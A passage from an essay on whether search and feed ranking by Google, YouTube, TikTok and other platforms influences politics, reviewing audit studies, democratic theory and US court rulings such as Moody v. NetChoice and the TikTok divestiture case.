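The pages were favourable to immigration on average, but the first few links were nearly always neutral, usually government sites or encyclopedias such as Wikipedia. Favourable and more political pages tended to come lower down. Since people mostly read the top of the list, Google's ordering made the results less slanted than the same 30 links would have been in no particular order. The results varied a great deal by search term. "Diversity" and "integration" returned very favourable pages, "Islam" returned neutral ones such as school study guides, and "crime and ethnicity" returned a political mixture. People in every municipality would have seen essentially the same links in a slightly different order.

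The comparison between ranked and unranked links is clever, but it starts from 30 links that Google had already chosen. The audit also can't test whether Google adapts to a person's history, because the researchers had erased that history.

Schultheiß, Niemann and Lewandowski (2026), in *Bias or Balance?*, found a similar pattern in Germany. They took 38 policy statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, a popular official website that matches voters with parties, turned each into a search, and collected the top ten results from Google and Bing shortly before the 2024 European election. Five students judged whether each page agreed with the statement. Most pages were neutral, more of them on Google than on Bing, and public authorities and news organisations supplied most of the results. The pages that took a position were closer to the positions of left-leaning parties than to those of right-leaning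 ones. But the students often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.158 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the labels are noisy.

Earlier audits have found a modest left lean in Google's results, according to the overview in *Novelty in News Search*. As with Epstein's recordings, such a lean doesn't prove that Google prefers the left, because a page full of government agencies and large newspapers will share whatever lean those institutions have.

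### Slanted questions

Defenders of the limited-effects view treat the search term as the user's own choice, and there is evidence that people choose terms that match their politics. *The Search Query Filter Bubble* (Ekström, Madison and colleagues, 2023) offered participants several possible searches on a topic, and people tended to pick the one that matched their own leaning, on every topic except Islam. When the researchers ran the searches on Google, the leaning of the search term explained about 36% of the variation in the leaning of the top six results.

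Poudel and Weninger (2025) claim in *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* that search engines reinforce a slant that the user supplies. In late September 2024, they searched the news sections of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for 57 controversial topics. They searched for each topic on its own, with "Biden" added and with "Trump" added, and used the top 20 results. Adding a politician's name made the headlines more varied, especially on Bing and DuckDuckGo, while Google's results changed least.

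Their own data don't fit the idea of reinforcement well. Searches with "Trump" added, which the researchers count as right-leaning, returned more left-leaning sources than other searches on all three engines. They suggest that the engines may be balancing the slant of the search, or that left-leaning outlets write more about Trump. The second explanation also points to a problem with the design, because adding "Trump" to a search about abortion changes its subject. Opponents of Trump also type his name as often as supporters do, perhaps more. Ekström and colleagues came closer to testing the real question, because their participants picked the searches themselves.

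However, the same words typed on the same day led to more partisan sources on Bing and DuckDuckGo than on Google. Search companies therefore partly decide how closely results follow the slant of a question, even when users choose it entirely themselves.

### Separating recommendation from preference on YouTube

YouTube users don't need to type anything, so recommendations could have more influence on what they watch. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to work out what people would have watched without recommendations. They chose 125 viewing histories, covering October 2021 to December 2022, from an American panel run by Nielsen, the audience-measurement company. Of these, 32 were almost entirely centrist, and the rest came from people who watched a lot of far-right material, a group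 that accounts for only about 1% of all the histories in the panel.

For each history, the researchers had four logged-in sock puppets watch the same 60 videos in the same order as the real person, which gave YouTube's ranking system the same information about all four. One sock puppet then watched the next 60 videos from the person's history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always played the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

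The researchers defined preference as a subtraction:

preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the bot watched

Suppose the person's next 60 videos score an average of 0.15, just short of the 0.16 at which the researchers class a video as far right, and those played by the bot following the top recommendation average 0.05. The researchers would attribute the difference of 0.10 to the person's own taste. If the bot's videos had been more partisan than the person's, the difference would have been negative, and YouTube would have been pushing the person toward more partisan videos.

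The differences were positive for all three kinds of bot, but they were small for centrist viewers and large for heavy viewers of far-right channels. For the far-right group, the bots that followed YouTube's recommendations ended up with much more moderate videos than the real person had watched. A separate test on far-left viewers gave similar results. When the researchers switched bots with a far-right history to a centrist person's viewing, far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

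Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that individual preferences mostly determine what people watch, and that recommendations have a moderating effect if they have any. This is convincing for passive viewers. But the comparison between real users and bots has a flaw when applied to active partisans, because the real users also saw YouTube's recommendations. Someone who always picks the most partisan of 30 suggested videos will watch more partisan material than a bot that picks one at random. The method attributes that whole difference to preference, even though YouTube put the video on the list.

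The study also covers only desktop viewing after 2019, when YouTube changed its ranking to recommend less "borderline content". YouTube said the change cut the time people spent watching such content by 50% to 70%. If that is true, it counts against the view that demand decides everything, because the company changed what people watched by changing the ranking while their tastes stayed the same.

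*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) challenges this view more directly. The study used bots with no viewing history, so the ranking system had no user preferences to follow. Between January and April 2022, before the first round of the French presidential election, the bots made more than 12,000 visits to YouTube's French news section. On each visit, a bot opened a random video and let autoplay play the next four, while the researchers recorded the recommendations beside the videos.

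From the first step, nearly all the recommended videos by identifiable politicians came from the far left or the far right, with the far left well ahead. Politicians of the centre, the moderate left and the moderate right together received fewer than 1,500 of 1.31 million recommendations. Autoplay did little to widen this gap, but it moved viewers away from journalism. Between the first and fifth videos, recommendations of established news outlets fell by 29% and those of YouTube's own creators rose by 28%.

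The French study doesn't contradict the American one, because it shows what a new visitor gets, while the American study compared recommendations with what committed partisans watched. Figeac and colleagues admit that they can't separate YouTube's ranking from the supply of videos, and supply could explain a lot. Of the 1,000 sources they classified, only five were on the moderate left and two in the centre. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the most prominent candidate of the far left, may have dominated because he posted popular videos and his moderate rivals mostly didn't. Even so, the claim that ranking follows users' loyalties can't explain what a system shows to someone who hasn't revealed any.

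### Time on social media and the ability to tell true from false

Even if ranking changes what people see, it may not change their beliefs. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) tested whether people become worse at telling true claims from false ones when they spend more time on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram. One of the team, R. Kelly Garrett of Ohio State University, had studied the question in two earlier elections. In *Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections* (2019), he reported that using social media for political information slightly increased false beliefs about Barack Obama in 2012, mostly among strong partisans. He found no overall effect on beliefs about the campaign issues of 2016.

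The new study followed two panels of Americans. One answered five surveys around the 2020 election, and the other answered seven monthly surveys about COVID-19 from December 2020. Tracking software recorded the apps and websites that 624 people in the first panel and 1,010 in the second used on their phones, tablets and computers. These records are useful because people are bad at estimating their own screen time.

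Before each survey, the researchers found news stories that had recently drawn a lot of engagement on social media and wrote short statements of their central claims, some true and some false. Participants rated each statement on a six-point scale from "definitely true" to "definitely false". The researchers converted these ratings into a score, where 1 means perfect sorting of true from false and 0.5 means guessing, and the average was about 0.75. Because the same people answered several times, the researchers could check whether a person did worse after weeks of heavier use than after weeks of lighter use.

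They found no significant decline on any of the four platforms in either panel, even among people who considered a platform their most important source of news. The only three significant results were gains. People who reported using YouTube more did slightly better in both panels, as did those who reported using Twitter more in the COVID-19 panel. None of these gains appeared in the tracking data, so they probably reflect errors in what people reported.

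The result is strong evidence against the idea that social media makes the general public more gullible. It is much weaker evidence about ranking, because the researchers measured how long people spent on a platform, not what they saw there. An hour on Facebook counted the same whether the feed showed baby photos or election rumours. Participants also judged widely shared stories while journalists were constantly warning about false claims, and the researchers did not ask whether time on a platform had changed which issues participants cared about or how they would vote.

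### What averages leave out

Budak and colleagues concede much of this, accepting that recommendations and demand shape each other in feedback loops that make the two hard to separate. Somebody who searches for "crime and ethnicity" may have seen the phrase in a feed the week before. A YouTube viewer's history of 60 videos includes some that YouTube suggested. Researchers who start measuring at the search or at the sixtieth video count all earlier influence as the person's own choice. The direct evidence that people choose what they see is therefore stronger for the last step than for the years before it.

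They also agree that averages hide small groups, and they want platforms to measure exposure at the extremes, where they think the risk of real harm is greatest. In Robertson's 2020 data, 7% of participants accounted for 90% of the unreliable news opened from Google. These heavy users have probably already decided whom to support, so the danger lies more in what they might do. Budak and colleagues mention research linking social media to hate crimes and civil unrest.

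An average over all users also doesn't show what the undecided voters Epstein worries about see, since they read little political news. None of the search and YouTube studies examined these voters separately. Evidence is scarce from countries outside the United States and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect people in those countries to see more false content, partly because platforms spend less on moderation there. In 2020, only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content went to countries other than the United States.

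The argument also can't establish that a company would fail if it tried to tilt its results. Robertson's two papers are compatible, since the first tested rankings that he and Epstein had rigged and the second examined Google's own. David Lazer, a co-author of the second, said in *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'* (Stening, 2023) that Google could plausibly put people's favourite news sites first, and that some users might be happier if it did. "But they don't," he said. Another co-author, Katherine Ognyanova, said in Rutgers' *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?* that the findings don't let platforms like Google "off the hook". The study recorded how Google ranked news in two election years, and Google can change that ranking without asking its users.

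## The view that undisclosed ranking power is undemocratic in itself

Epstein and his critics disagree about how many votes a ranking can move. Some political philosophers think that even a precise answer would not settle whether secret ranking power is undemocratic. A judge who takes a bribe does wrong even if she would have ruled the same way without it. Similarly, a company that secretly decides what millions of citizens see may do wrong even if every election turns out as it would have anyway. This view still requires that companies can influence what people read, because nobody could reasonably object to a ranking that had no such effect. Companies undoubtedly have that power, and the view does not require evidence that it changes votes.

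To compare the arguments, suppose a platform halves the score of every political post, whichever side the post supports, and tells nobody. The news report in the earlier example falls from 0.055 to 0.0275 and the provocation from 0.045 to 0.0225. The report still ranks above the provocation, but a recipe video that scores 0.03 now ranks above both. The audience for political posts may shrink by much more than their scores, as in Narayanan's simulation. Suppose also that every party loses the same share of its audience, so no candidate gains and Epstein would have no shift in votes to measure.

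### What citizens need from the media

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2022) argues in *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* that people who lose a vote have reason to accept the result if everyone affected could take part as an equal and the vote followed a real discussion of the relevant issues, information and proposals, with arguments for and against. Parliaments and courts have rules that secure such a discussion, but the general public does not. People also vote alone, so the quality of their reasons depends heavily on what the media have presented to them.

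Habermas doesn't expect citizens to agree. People correct their mistakes only if others may contradict them, so he wants a permanent conflict of opinions, provided that everyone is arguing about the same issues. Journalists make this possible by choosing topics, checking claims and setting rival positions side by side. *A New Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere?* raises the difficulty that modern societies often lack a shared religion or worldview around which such a debate could form. Habermas thinks that the less citizens have in common to begin with, the more they need to form their opinions together.

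Platforms let anyone publish, but nobody on them does the journalists' job. Their ranking systems select what appears, as when X's system picks 35 posts from a few thousand. Habermas is wrong to write that the companies "neither produce, nor edit nor select" this content, and a few pages later he himself calls such platforms "far from neutral". Correcting the mistake strengthens his case, because platforms refuse the responsibility that he thinks comes with selecting. He concludes that they should be liable for the news they spread even when they didn't write it, and that maintaining media in which all citizens can debate is a "constitutional imperative". Patberg (2025), in *What is Social Media's Place in Democracy?*, points out that Habermas leaves open what this imperative would require.

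Habermas also fears that people who rely on social media are retreating into closed circles of like-minded people. He admits that he lacks the data to test this, and the search and YouTube studies in the previous section give it little support. In the 2019 European survey he cites, 77% of people named television as a main source of national political news and 20% named social media. But his complaint about responsibility does not depend on whether echo chambers exist.

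He can't condemn the halving of political posts without looking at the posts themselves. Fewer people would come across the same public issues, and a user who saw little politics might assume that little was happening. But he judges public debate by the quality of the contributions, and if most of the posts were insults and rumours, pushing them down could improve it. He can still object that nobody has to defend the cut.

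In *Shaping the web* (2007, first published in 2000), Introna and Nissenbaum make a simpler objection. They argue that search engines systematically give some sites prominence at the expense of others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident, and that this narrows what the web can do for society. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality*, one estimate at the time put the web at 800 million pages, and no leading search engine indexed more than a small part of it. Private companies were using their own criteria to distribute visibility, which Introna and Nissenbaum regard as a public good.

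The term "public good" fits loosely here. Economists use it for things like street lighting, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, but only one page can come first in a ranking. The argument works better if the term means that everybody has a stake in how companies share out something scarce. On that reading, it is fair to criticize a platform for halving political posts whether or not it announces the change, because the criterion stays private either way.

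*Does Google shape what we know?* disagrees, on the grounds that search engines only direct attention to material others have made, and that users collectively determine the results. This is partly right, since users supply the links and clicks, but the company decides how much each of them counts.

### When hidden influence is manipulation

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish three ways of influencing someone. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's judgement, and coercion removes the acceptable alternatives. Manipulation works covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in a person's decision-making to serve the manipulator's ends.

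One of their cases is the ride-hailing company Uber. When drivers tried to stop work, the app might tell them that they were $10 away from making $330. The message could be true and still manipulate them into driving longer, because $330 was an arbitrary figure and people hate to stop just short of a goal.

Susser and colleagues argue that the harm is to autonomy, meaning a person's ability to make decisions she can recognise and endorse as her own. They think software makes this harm easier to inflict because companies can learn each user's weak points from surveillance and adjust what she sees accordingly. They also think the harm matters more in politics than in shopping, where people may tolerate some outside influence on their decisions.

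Halving all political posts is covert, but it isn't manipulation on this definition. Readers rarely notice the effect of position, but if relying on that weakness counted as manipulation, every feed would manipulate everyone, including a chronological one, because every feed has to put something at the top. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) uses a stricter definition, which requires the influencer to target the vulnerability. The platform would meet it if it lowered political posts only for people it predicted were likely to forget to vote when they hear nothing about an election.

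Thomas Christiano, in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* (2022), also begins with manipulation but focuses more on who is exposed to it. He rejects the idea that manipulating someone means not caring whether she has good reasons, because a person can manipulate with regret. For him, A manipulates B by knowingly using a flaw in B's reasoning to lead her to a conclusion she would not otherwise have reached. He extends this to campaigns aimed at large numbers of people, which need to work on only a few of them. Such a campaign counts as "objective manipulation" if its organisers at least welcome the damage to people's reasoning and the victims aren't to blame for it. A company that knew anger was clouding its users' judgement and welcomed this could qualify, but one that merely didn't care how they reason would not.

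This is a problem for democracy because the victims are not a random group. Christiano holds that citizens should have equal shares of effective political power, and that a vote is only part of that power. People also need informational power, which is the ability to work out how politics affects their interests and the ability to get a message to others. He compares a voter without the first ability to someone who owns a car but can't drive it and has no idea where to go.

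Christiano explains the inequality with a model of two equally intelligent groups, employers and employees. Employers need to know something about law and politics for their jobs, and their friends and relatives know similar things, so they pick up good political information without looking for it. Employees follow orders in simple jobs and pick up much less. They depend more on television, social media and whatever catches their attention, and they get less practice in judging it. Algorithmic targeting undermines political equality when the people paying for it have interests that conflict with those of the recipients, whose circumstances have left them badly equipped to judge what they are sent. The same technique can be harmless to someone who knows the subject, as Christiano finds with Amazon's book recommendations.

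He calls this "extremely speculative", and the model can't replace evidence about which voters are misled by what. It does bring out a point missing from the other arguments, that halving the posts is neutral between parties but not between classes. A lawyer would still hear about a labour bill at work, while a warehouse worker who gets her politics from her phone might not hear about it at all. If the platform left paid advertisements alone, richer groups could also use them to regain the reach that everyone else had lost. The cut reduces the informational power of those who had least, though it isn't manipulation, because it doesn't use anyone's faulty reasoning.

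### Who has the right to govern attention

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argues that ranking is a way of governing people. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes, and platforms affect all three. They can determine whether a business succeeds, control what users can do to one another, and influence what users believe and want. They also give some users power over others, for example by helping a crowd harass someone.

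*Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, another Lazar essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains why a platform can't escape this role by leaving people alone. Lazar imagines an authority that decides what language a community speaks and can update it for everyone at once. Telling it not to interfere with speech would be useless, since any language it chose would make some things easier to say than others. A platform is in much the same position because it has to order posts somehow. Even a chronological feed, which he credits with not judging anyone's posts, would leave users to do the sorting and make it harder for people with a common cause to find one another.

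Lazar asks three questions about any such power: whether it serves good ends, whether the people using it have the right to, and whether they follow proper procedures. He explicitly leaves aside the dispute over how much damage platforms do. To show that good results aren't enough, he imagines an advanced AI system that manages all public communication fairly and to everyone's benefit. Even then, he says, we'd have to ask what gave it the right to rule.

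The company in our example might have had a legitimate aim if its feed had been full of abuse, but it fails on procedure. Lazar wants those who govern to publish their rules in advance, apply them openly and consistently, and let others review the results and hold them to account. This matters because someone at the company has to decide which posts are political. A party broadcast plainly is, but a complaint about rent or a nurse's account of her ward is much less clear, and an engineer could settle these cases in a way that hurt one side while the rule still looked neutral. Lazar doesn't think the company must notify every author. When many small ranking decisions add up to a harm, he thinks it more useful for outsiders to be able to inspect the whole system.

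If a platform disclosed that it was ranking certain posts lower, that would answer much of the objection to secrecy, but not the question of whether it had the right to do so. A rule can be public and consistent even if whoever imposes it has no right to. *Political philosophy of data and AI* (2022) similarly argues that theories of legitimacy were built around states and have trouble with the power of "democratically unauthorised corporations".

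Some philosophers go further and object to the power even when nobody uses it. They call such power domination, and the traditional example is a slave whose kind master never gives a cruel order but could. Aytac (2022), in *Digital Domination*, applies the idea to social media companies, which can interfere arbitrarily with people's choices as citizens because they partly set the terms of public debate. Aytac says that direct control over political speech gives the companies a quasi-public power.

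On this argument, the wrong is that the company can halve the posts' scores without anyone being able to stop it. That was already true before the company did it, and would still be true if the company quietly restored the old scores. Announcing the change wouldn't help either, unless it gave somebody the means to object and be heard.

The domination argument applies only to arbitrary power, meaning power without effective checks such as legal punishment, so it doesn't imply that everyone who could harm you is your master. Your neighbour could break your windows tonight, but the law would punish him. Whether a platform has arbitrary power is partly a factual question. The main check that Zittrain saw, the risk of losing users, is weak protection against something users are unlikely to discover. Secrecy therefore matters to the domination argument, though the argument isn't mainly about secrecy,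 because power is much harder to check when people can't see it being used.

### Newspapers also select in private

Newspaper editors reject most of the stories they could run and don't publish their reasons. Many papers belong to rich people with strong opinions. If undisclosed selection were wrong in itself, the free press would have been undemocratic from the start.

This is a good objection to the claim that hidden influence is always wrong. Christiano accepts much of it. He doesn't know how television companies choose the advertisements he sees, or how a bookshop owner decides which books to display, and he doubts that the obscurity of algorithms is different in kind. He does think the amount of data, the precision of the targeting and the speed are new. The objection doesn't affect his own argument, which doesn't depend on secrecy. By that argument, a tabloid owner who exploits badly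 informed readers for his own ends would threaten political equality too. The objection doesn't affect Susser and colleagues' argument either, since they object only to hidden influence that exploits a weakness, and choosing a lead story usually doesn't.

Habermas responds to this objection by granting that newspapers, like platforms, are private companies funded largely by advertising. But a newspaper has identifiable editors who answer for what it prints, and it has to correct false reports. Its readers expect it to meet standards of truth and relevance, and they can complain when it doesn't. Its rivals can also see its front page, which they can't do with a personalised feed.

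The contrast makes newspapers look somewhat better than they are. In the survey he cites, 41% of Europeans doubted that their national media were free from political and economic influence. Corrections apply to false statements, so a paper that ignores a subject for a year has nothing to correct, and the platform in our example does wrong by the same kind of neglect. Readers who notice the gap can buy another paper, but in a town with only one, they may be no better off than users of a dominant platform.

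The comparison with newspapers is a bigger problem for Introna and Nissenbaum, because newspapers also distribute visibility by private criteria. To explain why search engines are worse, they need an argument about scale, which was harder to make in 2000, when several engines competed, than it is now that one company dominates search. The domination argument is consistent with the comparison, because one person who owned every newspaper in a country and answered to nobody would also dominate its citizens. Many democracies limit media concentration for roughly that reason.

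The best answer to the objection comes from Lazar, who thinks the important thing about platforms is that they stand between people. An editor who drops politics from the paper, or rejects a reader's letter about it, leaves readers free to discuss it with one another. When a platform halves the number of political posts it shows, a woman who writes to her 300 followers about the closure of the local hospital reaches fewer of them, so the company has weakened her side of a conversation with people who chose to hear from her.

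### Users who would rather not know

Many users would not read an explanation of their feed, and some would be glad to see less politics. If people are content with a feed they don't understand, it isn't clear who has grounds to complain.

Consent weakens the argument from autonomy more than it weakens the others. An adult who knowingly lets software choose her reading has made her own decision, as she does when she asks a friend to pick a restaurant. The argument therefore applies only to influence beyond what she agreed to. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document which, it said, described how the company could detect when teenagers felt "useless" or "a failure" and let advertisers reach them at those moments. Facebook called the report misleading and said the research was not for targeting advertisements. Susser and colleagues use the case to show what is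 possible. People who accept a personalised feed have not thereby agreed to be targeted in this way.

Christiano distinguishes between people who can't protect themselves and people who could but don't bother. He thinks the second group may damage public debate but doesn't threaten political equality. But he also thinks people aren't responsible for failing to seek information they don't know they lack. Users of the platform that halved political posts are in that position. They may not care how the feed works in general, but they never had the chance to decide whether they cared about this change.

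The objection that users don't care is weakest against the arguments about public debate and authority, because one person can't waive other people's interest in them. Most citizens never attend a trial, but that doesn't justify holding trials in secret, because they benefit when reporters and lawyers can attend. The critics' argument likewise doesn't require every user to read the ranking rules, as long as enough people who would notice a problem can read them.

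Lazar makes a related reply to the claim that users consent when they sign up. Once most people are on a network, someone who refuses its terms loses access to those people and gains no alternative forum. Some of the harms, such as harassment and false information, also fall on people who never joined. And a society has an interest in deciding together how its public debate works, which isn't satisfied when users individually accept a platform's terms.

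Lazar applies the same reasoning to proposals that would let users choose their own ranking system, and here he may disagree with the domination theorists. If the whole problem is the power to tilt rankings, dispersing that power among many competing systems would go a long way towards solving it. Lazar doubts this would be enough, because choices that suit each user can still add up to a poor public debate.

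### Who could grant the authority

Lazar doesn't want elected governments to run feeds, even if companies have no right to govern attention. He calls democratic authorisation the gold standard, but states are the most powerful organisations in the world, and public debate exists partly to keep them in check. If democracies controlled feeds, authoritarian governments could more easily claim the same control. Many users would also live outside the country making the rules and have no vote there.

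Lazar's compromise is for legislatures to set a broad mandate and stay out of daily decisions. Independent public platforms modeled on the BBC, or private companies with different financial incentives, would then carry it out. Companies may reply that ranking is their own protected speech. He answers that someone who sets the terms on which other people deal with one another can't treat those terms as mere self-expression.

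In the meantime, he allows that a company can have provisional authority if it is competent, sincerely aims for good public communication and has no better alternative to hand power to. By that standard, the platform in our example might have been entitled to halve its political posts if it had published the rule, explained what counted as political and let outsiders check whether debate improved. Because it acted quietly, nobody outside the company can tell whether it qualified.

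## The view that ranking is editorial speech and state control the greater danger

Unlike Lazar, the US Supreme Court and many defenders of free speech regard ranking as a company's own expression. They think a company acts as an editor when it chooses and orders other people's material, and that a government with the power to correct the ranking would be more dangerous than any company.

The argument that state control is the greater danger rests mostly on incentives. A company that tilts its feed may win a friendlier regulator, but politicians have more at stake because what voters read can decide whether they win or lose office. The state can also fine and prosecute, and its rules bind every platform at once. Currently, Google and Bing return different results for the same words, so someone who distrusts one can try the other. Defenders of this view can accept that a platform might secretly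 favour a candidate and still prefer that to an official who decides what counts as fair.

In the United States the argument is also constitutional. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, not that of private companies. If ranking is speech, a law dictating how a company ranks content is suspect from the start.

### Search results as an editor's choices

*First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* (Volokh and Falk, 2012) is the best-known statement of the legal case. Google commissioned the paper when rivals were accusing it of placing its own specialised results above theirs.

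Volokh and Falk compare search engines to newspapers. An editor decides which agency stories to run and which to put at the top of the front page, and the government may not overrule her. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that had attacked them. A search engine likewise picks a few pages out of billions and puts them in order. Software does the sorting, but engineers decide how it should estimate which pages are useful, as Google's did early on when they chose to count links from other sites. Volokh and Falk also see no safe limit to regulation. If regulators could reorder results about restaurants, they could reorder the results for "the best book about Mitt Romney".

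Two federal courts had already accepted versions of this argument. In 2014 a federal judge in New York applied it to Baidu, the Chinese search engine, after campaigners for democracy in China accused the company of hiding their work from American users on Beijing's behalf. He dismissed the case because Baidu was entitled to choose its own results. The editorial argument can therefore protect a search engine even when it is accused of censoring for a foreign government.

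Volokh and Falk rely on the market to punish bad editors, since users who find Google's results skewed can easily switch to another search engine. Like the commercial check that Zittrain described, this works only if users notice the skew. A post on the law blog Balkinization (2018) raises a different doubt, that people don't see search results as the company's own opinion in the way they see a publisher's choices. Volokh and Falk reply that users assume the search engine judged each link worth showing. That is probably true, but users can believe Google found a page relevant without believing it is campaigning for the candidate the page praises.

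### A search engine as an adviser

In *Speech Engines* (2014), James Grimmelmann compares a search engine to an adviser that helps users pursue their own goals. He rejects the idea that it is an editor and the older idea that it is a neutral pipe for other people's websites, because he thinks both treat users as a passive audience. He therefore argues that the law should protect users' access to good search engines and require those search engines to be loyal to them.

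Users want different things, so there is no correct ranking. Grimmelmann therefore thinks a search engine's dishonesty can justify regulation, but disagreement with its results can't. In *Speech Engines Goes Gold*, a 2014 post on his blog, he says the key is whether a search engine is deliberately "underplaying its hand".

Suppose a search engine puts three hostile articles about a candidate at the top because its engineers' best formula rates them most relevant. Grimmelmann would leave that ranking alone, even if the formula is poor. But if the company thinks other articles would serve the user better and buries them to hurt the candidate, it has betrayed the user. Epstein fears this kind of rigging, and Grimmelmann's theory would let a court condemn it without deciding what balanced results look like.

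Dishonest ranking is hard to prove, because an honest and a dishonest page of results could be identical, and only internal emails or testimony would show which was which. The theory also fits feeds less well than search, because someone who opens a feed hasn't asked a question, so it is harder to say what an honest answer would have been.

### What the Supreme Court said about feeds

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to limit how large platforms treat users' posts. The Texas law barred them from removing, demoting or labelling a post because of the viewpoint it expressed. Trade associations for the companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled on both laws in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). All nine justices agreed to send the cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a majority, explained why Texas was unlikely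 to succeed in applying its law to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

Kagan relied on *Tornillo* and on a 1995 case in which the Court let the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade exclude a gay and lesbian group. She wrote that someone who compiles other people's speech into her own product is speaking, even if she accepts nearly everything and nobody mistakes each item for her opinion. Her reasoning largely answers the Balkinization objection as a matter of law, at least for feeds. Texas said it wanted a better balance of views, and Kagan answered that a state may not alter private speech to reach its own idea of "speech nirvana". She pointed out that the *Tornillo* court had heard similar complaints that a few owners dominated the news, and had struck down the law despite some sympathy with those complaints.

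The Texas law gives good reason to fear state control. Officials presented it as a ban on discrimination, but its main sponsor complained that "West Coast oligarchs" silenced conservatives. The state's lawyer told the Court that, under the law, a platform could remove all posts about Al-Qaeda but couldn't remove only those that supported it.

Kagan's reasoning would probably also protect the platform in the earlier example that secretly halved the score of every political post. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, went further in a separate opinion. She wrote that if people at a company decide to remove posts promoting a particular candidate, and write software to do it, the First Amendment protects that choice. The privacy group EPIC, in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, reads the decision more narrowly and stresses that the government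 can still regulate curation for a valid reason. Kagan said that states can enforce competition law, for instance, but she ruled out regulating to create a fairer mix of views, which is the reason most people worried about tilted feeds would give.

### Feeds that only follow the user

In a footnote, Kagan said the Court was not dealing with feeds whose software responds "solely to how users act online" and applies no standards of the company's own. Barrett suggested the answer might be different for such feeds, and for an AI tool that determines on its own which posts are "hateful".

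In state courts, TikTok has argued that its recommendations are protected speech. Fourteen states were suing it in October 2024, mostly over harm to young users. At least ten of them have defeated its attempts to have the cases dismissed, according to Alexander Zhao's *TikTok After Moody*, a note in Harvard's law and technology journal. Some judges relied on Kagan's footnote. Others said the claims were about design features such as endless scrolling, not the content of the videos.

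Zhao proposes testing whether the ranking system uses anything about the videos themselves. Illinois alleges that TikTok's system uses only records of how people reacted to videos, and so conveys no human preference about content. The law professor Jack Balkin objects that people programmed the system to maximise engagement, which is a human aim like any other. Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, also law professors, think almost every feed has standards of its own.

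The facts seem to support Douek and Lakier. A court has to accept a state's allegations at this early stage, but the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) describes TikTok as promoting and demoting some content for business and other reasons. X's published code also combines predictions with hand-written rules. Zhao's test may work for one component of a ranking system, but a company could defeat it for the whole feed by adding a few editorial rules.

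The test also gives the weakest protection to a company that ranks by predicted engagement and has no political aims, and the strongest to one that sets out to help a party. Anyone worried about covert influence on elections would want the reverse. Courts have been more willing to allow limits that don't depend on viewpoint. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (September 2025), the Ninth Circuit mostly refused to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children without parental consent.

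### TikTok and the argument from covert manipulation

In 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok, which had 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The government argued that the app was a threat because China could use it to collect Americans' data and secretly manipulate what they saw through its ranking.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2024), accepted both in December. It assumed that the law had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires a compelling reason and no milder measure that would work about as well. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. But it said that ByteDance had censored content elsewhere at China's demand, and the judges noted that TikTok never squarely denied this. ByteDance also had an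 internal Communist Party committee, which the company's chief editor headed in 2022.

The judges did not consider the law censorship, because a new owner could show exactly the same videos and Americans could still watch as much Chinese propaganda as they liked. The law removed only China's ability to arrange the feed in secret. This resembles the domination argument, but the judges applied their reasoning only to a foreign adversary, and they added that the First Amendment would bar the US government from having similar control over a platform.

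The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025 without deciding whether the fear of covert manipulation could have justified it. The Court found that Congress would have passed the law for data protection alone, and it applied the less demanding test of intermediate scrutiny. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the outcome and welcomed the Court's decision not to rule on manipulation. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote, adding that journalists and publishers routinely choose stories in ways that are less than transparent.

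Gorsuch is right that an official who could punish secret selection could investigate any newsroom, but his comparison to newsrooms fits TikTok less well. Newspaper readers don't see how editors choose stories, but they know whose newspaper it is. The government feared that TikTok users, who had not been told there was an editor, would mistake Beijing's choices for their own tastes.

President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. In January 2026 TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture in which Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX hold 15% each and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. The venture announced that it would retrain the ranking system on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. The law required that a sale end any cooperation with ByteDance over the ranking system, but it did not require the new owners to tell users how they rank content,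 and under *Moody* those owners can probably tilt the feed as they wish. During the year of postponements, TikTok's survival in the United States depended on the president's goodwill, a kind of state power over a platform that no court has reviewed.

### Pressure without a law

Officials often don't need a statute. They can complain, threaten and hint, and a company with much to lose may change its rankings quietly.

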